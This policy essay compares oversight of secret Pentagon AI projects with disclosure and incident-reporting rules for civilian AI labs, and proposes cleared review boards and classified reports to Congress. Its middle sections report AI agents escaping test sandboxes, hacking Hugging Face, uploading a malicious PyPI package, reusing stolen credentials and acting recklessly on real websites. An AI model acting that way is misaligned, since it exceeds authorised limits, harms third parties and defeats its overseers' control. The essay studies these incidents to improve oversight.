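The October review also shows how slow outside oversight can be. A Senate committee asked for it in 2024, and the audit lasted from September of that year until October 2026. During that time, the Pentagon moved its chief AI office from the Deputy Secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA. The move could help the responsible-AI staff influence research earlier, but it also places them under an official whose main job is to advance technology.

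### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office in November because Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order did not change existing AI regulations or mark a technical advance.

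The redesign of the office's website matters more for oversight. By late November its leadership page named only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, whereas earlier versions had listed other officials and described how the office was organised. Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the software that helps commanders find and strike targets.

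The missing details may return, as new offices often take time to update their websites. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, accepted that reorganising is normal but said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Members of Congress can still ask the Pentagon for the names, but a researcher or journalist who wants to question how the office tests its models may no longer know whom to ask.

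### The Pentagon's case for speed

The administration argues that slow adoption is dangerous too. In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier governments for bureaucracy that kept advanced tools from troops while rivals used military AI with little regard for human oversight. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth put the department on a "wartime footing" and called for it to become an "AI first" force. He set new timelines and told officials to measure how AI affects missions.

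A simple calculation shows when this argument is strongest. Suppose a better recogniser would prevent two drone attacks a month, and reviewing it takes three months. The delay allows six attacks that the recogniser would have prevented. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of catching a serious fault, it prevents more harm than it causes only if that fault would have done more damage than 60 attacks. If the review takes a week, the threshold falls to about five attacks.

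The Pentagon is therefore right that delay can do harm, but the calculation is also a reason to hire enough people to finish reviews quickly. Cutting the testing office saves money and may remove some duplicated work, but it could also make each review slower or less thorough, especially if the department wants to test more AI at the same time.

The case for removing checks from research is weaker because few apply to it. Oversight also does not seem to have been the main obstacle for the Navy's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures software, since the Pentagon blamed its delays on technical problems and a shortage of experts.

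Hegseth is now trying to speed up the use of drones by creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes a promise to "operationalize adaptation", which could equally mean that engineers update the drones faster or that the drones learn by themselves.

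Creating a full command of this kind requires a change in the law. The project's leaders were due to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote in their memo of 30 November that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This would let the Pentagon start some of the work before Congress agreed to the command, but the Secretary can delegate only powers he already has, and Congress would still control the money.

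## How does that oversight compare with the rules for civilian labs?

Civilian labs have to disclose more to the public about their most advanced models than the Pentagon does about its secret projects. The Pentagon tests weapons more formally and has stronger powers to stop a project and punish the people responsible. Neither set of rules reliably forces anyone to disclose early warning signs, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test without injuring anyone.

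### What civilian labs must do

The main American law in force is California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

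Models that a company uses only internally get less public scrutiny. The company sends the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months, through a confidential channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

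SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities and lets them sue an employer that retaliates. However, only the state's attorney general can seek fines for breaking the law's safety and disclosure rules. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In February a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

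New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will be able to write more detailed rules.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training material. They have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, test the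 model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can demand access to a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test models before release. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

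President Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order gave officials 60 days to design this arrangement and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

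The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, now helps to judge civilian models, but no civilian regulator has the same role for secret defence models. The tests behind the NSA's decisions are classified, so the public cannot check what threshold it applies. Two days after Trump signed the order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that companies whose models could serve as weapons had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful", as Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. The order relies on companies to act responsibly, because they can decline to take part.

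Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by early December 2026. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making companies submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release. In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury. Such a law could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, depending on its final wording. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

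### The two systems side by side

The table compares the rules in force with those for an American defence project.

| Question | California | European Union | US defence project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about a new system? | The public, at release | The Commission, if the model poses systemic risk | Pentagon officials, and Congress for the most secret programmes |
| Who may test it? | Whoever the company invites | The Commission can demand access | Military testers, and outsiders with clearance and permission |
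| What must the developer publish? | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training material | Nothing, if the work is secret |
| Where do incident reports go? | To a state office within 15 days | To the Commission, without undue delay | Up the chain of command, and sometimes to Congress |
| Who can stop the work? | The company | The company, or the Commission for sales in Europe | Officials, commanders, or Congress through the budget |
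| What are the penalties? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Discipline, lost contracts or prosecution |

The gap is narrower for work that is not secret. DARPA's research teams often publish their results, but whether they do depends on the contract and the researchers. A large developer in California, by contrast, must publish a report on every new frontier model.

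The gap is also narrower for models that a company has not released. California's public reports are due when a company makes a model available to others, so outsiders may know little about a more capable model that its own staff already use. The company is still free to talk about that model, unlike the developers of a secret defence project.

### What the exemptions say

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation does the work. A private company that builds a targeting system for a ministry therefore has the same exemption as the ministry. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

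The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". Countries also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of [their] national security interests", although it expects those activities to respect international law and democratic institutions. It sets no such expectation for armies, though international law still binds them independently of the treaty.

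California's law has a narrower exclusion. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", as does New York's. Neither law specifies who decides whether an activity is lawful, which is the central question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Governments have a good reason for some secrecy, since a public report on when a target recogniser fails would show an enemy how to fool it. That justifies withholding the details, but not necessarily exempting the whole activity. SB 53 lets companies remove material from a published document to protect American national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. A defence ministry could instead publish a redacted safety report on the same terms.

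### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's reports in 2026 are a good test of civilian disclosure because they concern serious failures that the company found in its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that agents running on its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It identified the incidents on 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

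Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment gave it access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.

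In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Its report of 9 September was harsher. Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

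The September report added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company found the transcripts in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, so preparing for the review improved the company's own investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A test model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed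 none of them. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Government testers can publish their failures too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its test in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

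These disclosures left important questions open. In a letter of 2 September, Congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often models it used internally had exceeded their permitted limits (Casar (2026)). A week later, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its experiments, which answered some of his points, but the company decided what to publish and when.

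### Why the reporting laws did not apply

None of the summer's break-ins triggered California's reporting law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company may need a long investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena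 argue that the law therefore requires companies to establish deception before they file the report that is supposed to help establish it. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The June order had treated cooperation as voluntary. Anthropic's October disclosure then prompted the White House to announce, through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, that AI companies must report and fix security incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. The requirement may still influence companies that want federal contracts, but it would probably have less effect on others.

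### What a defence lab would have had to publish

A defence lab testing a secret cyber agent for the Pentagon would probably not have had to publish anything if the agent had uploaded the same program to PyPI. Many defence contracts require companies to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a cyber incident that affects protected information on their own systems. But those reports are not public, and the rule deals mainly with attackers breaking in rather than agents getting out. The White House's October statement was aimed at AI companies, so it is unclear whether it would cover a government laboratory.

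The public might still hear about the attack from its victims. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's program automatically, and a company that investigated the break-in could publish what it found, though it might not be able to tell who was responsible. Anthropic could at first reach only two of its three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic may not have had a legal duty to publish either, but it was allowed to. Its staff could give METR the records, publish a transcript and correct the company's first explanation. An engineer on a classified project who did the same without permission could go to prison. Civilian labs are more open about incidents like these mainly because the law allows them to disclose what happened. Legal requirements to disclose matter much less.

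### What defence has that labs lack

Defence oversight has advantages over the rules for civilian labs. A major American weapon cannot go into full production until an independent testing office has reported on it, but no American law requires a lab to pass a test before it releases a model. The White House has also made agencies and commanders responsible for the AI they use, an approach that Horowitz supports.

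A chain of command gives people a duty to pass on bad news and somebody the authority to act on it. Labs do not always manage this. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. The attack on Hugging Face came to light in July. Military subordinates sometimes keep quiet too, but armed forces can punish people for it.

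Labs can act quickly when they choose to. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI isolated the research model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. But both companies made these decisions themselves, and another company might have carried on.

The Pentagon can also rely on criminal law. A court martial can imprison members of the armed forces for disobeying orders or neglecting their duties. Military law does not normally cover the civilian engineers who build most AI systems, but a contractor who lies about test results to get paid can face prosecution for fraud. Criminal law also applies to employees of civilian labs, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. However,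 prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which would be difficult if a model attacked a company that its developers had never heard of.

These penalties do not all encourage safety. Leaking a secret test report is much easier to prove than testing a system carelessly, so an engineer worried about a secret learning system may see more personal risk in speaking out than in staying silent. Whistleblower laws let people take classified complaints to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to the press.

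### A civilian model adapted for a defence ministry

Both sets of rules are relevant when a company adapts a public model for military use. For example, a large Californian company might train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, sell it in the United States and Europe, and then fine-tune a copy on secret examples so that a defence ministry can use it to interpret intercepted messages.

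The California and EU rules both still apply to the public model, because selling a copy to a ministry does not make the original a military product. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the copies.

| Version | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Applies | Applies |
| Copy for the French defence ministry | Exempt if only for defence | May require a new public report |
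| Copy for the Pentagon | Exempt if only for defence | May require a report, unless a federal contract conflicts |
| French copy later used by civilian police | Applies again | Same as before |

Even without the defence exemption, the fine-tuning would probably be too small to make anyone the provider of a new model under EU rules. The Commission's guidance sets that threshold at about a third of the computing used for the original training, or 10²⁶ operations here. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each piece of text, so fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 100 million pieces of text would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning on that scale could still change how the model responds to a request for help choosing targets.

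In California, SB 53 requires the company to publish a new report if it releases a "substantially modified" model. The company has a lot of discretion, because its own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. The duty to publish may also depend on the customer, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, but it has no such exception for a contract with France. The company could remove material from the report to protect trade secrets, public safety or the national security of the United States, but not the national security of France. California could thus require more openness about a French military model than about an American one, which its legislators probably did not intend.

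The public report on the original model may also be inaccurate for the military copy, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The company could address this by testing the copy again and sending the results to an official with clearance to read them. This would reveal nothing to an enemy, but it would work only if the official was independent of the people who ordered the model.

### Cleared outside reviewers

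One proposal is to give independent experts security clearances so they can inspect secret work. The United States has done this in other fields. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on secret defence problems since 1960. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, inspects nuclear weapons plants. The board cannot close a plant, but it publishes most of its recommendations, and the energy secretary must respond to them.

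A similar board for military AI could ask whether developers had tested if a system forgets what it learned earlier, limited what it could learn, and kept an earlier version to go back to. It could give its detailed findings to the Pentagon and Congress, and publish how many systems it had reviewed and how many needed more tests, since those totals would be of very little use to an enemy.

Such a board would have trouble finding members. Many of the people who best understand advanced models work for companies that sell to the Pentagon, or hope to. Academics have fewer conflicts of interest but may not want to do work they cannot publish. Higher pay, short terms and a rule against reviewing a current or recent employer might help.

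The government could also get rid of reviewers it disliked. The Pentagon moved to end JASON's main contract in 2019, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in to keep the group going. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret surveillance, leaving it with too few members to do its normal work. Congress could give a new board its own budget and a legal right to see documents, but might not be able to protect members from dismissal.

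Each additional reviewer could leak, and security officials may object on those grounds, but a dozen reviewers would add little to the risk on a project that hundreds of engineers already know about. The objection is stronger for very small programmes, where the board could send one or two people.

### Classified incident reports to Congress

Secret incident reports would require fewer new procedures, since Congress already receives similar ones. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. Intelligence agencies must tell the intelligence committees about significant failures. A new rule could also require a report when a military AI system acts outside its authorised limits or when learning damages a safety feature, whether or not anybody is hurt.

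Arnold and Llerena make several suggestions for civilian labs that would also suit the armed forces. They want reports to cover unexpected events and failures of safety measures, not just disasters. If an urgent report would get in the way of fixing the problem, they would accept a short notice first and the details later. They also recommend giving investigators the power to demand more information, because nobody can predict every question an incident will raise. California's plan to publish anonymised totals could also work for defence if the categories were broad enough to hide individual projects.

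Reporting every incident could give Congress more reports than it can use. If each of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses produced one minor incident a month, Congress would receive more than 4,500 reports a year, and the committees have few staff who could read them. It would make more sense to send serious cases immediately and summarise the rest every three months.

Developers might also search less carefully for problems if finding one created more work. Arnold and Llerena warn about this in civilian labs, where a company can avoid some reports by doing fewer risk assessments. A reporting rule for defence would therefore need a minimum standard of monitoring. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it went back and searched, and a rule that covered only known incidents would have given it a reason not to search.

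The most serious objection is that members of Congress may learn about a problem but be unable to do much about it. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not do so "wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong but could not say so in public. Most people found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. Secret reports help only if the members who read them can persuade colleagues to withhold money or change the law, so the rules should let them share a report with every member of the relevant committee.

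### International confidence-building measures

Countries could also agree to share limited information about military AI. Such steps, called confidence-building measures, aim to prevent misunderstandings rather than ban weapons. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Their model was a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking each other at sea. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents.

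Under a version for systems that learn, countries could agree to announce where they were testing them, keep a hotline open and say whether any of their weapons could add new kinds of target by themselves. If an unarmed naval drone entered another country's waters because it had learned to navigate incorrectly, its owner could use the hotline to explain the fault and offer to shut the drone down. The other country might not believe the explanation, since a country that was spying would give the same one, but it could check whether the drone stopped.

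Biological research shows the risk of relying on declarations. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories. The Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Many countries have never submitted these declarations regularly. A false declaration about AI would be even harder to expose, because a drone that learns can look exactly like one that does not.

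Rules about visible behaviour are therefore more promising than commitments about software, because a navy can see whether a drone keeps its distance, carries agreed markings or stops when its owner says it will. Such rules would not require a new treaty, which matters after the failure of the UN talks in November, but they would leave the research almost as secret as it is now.
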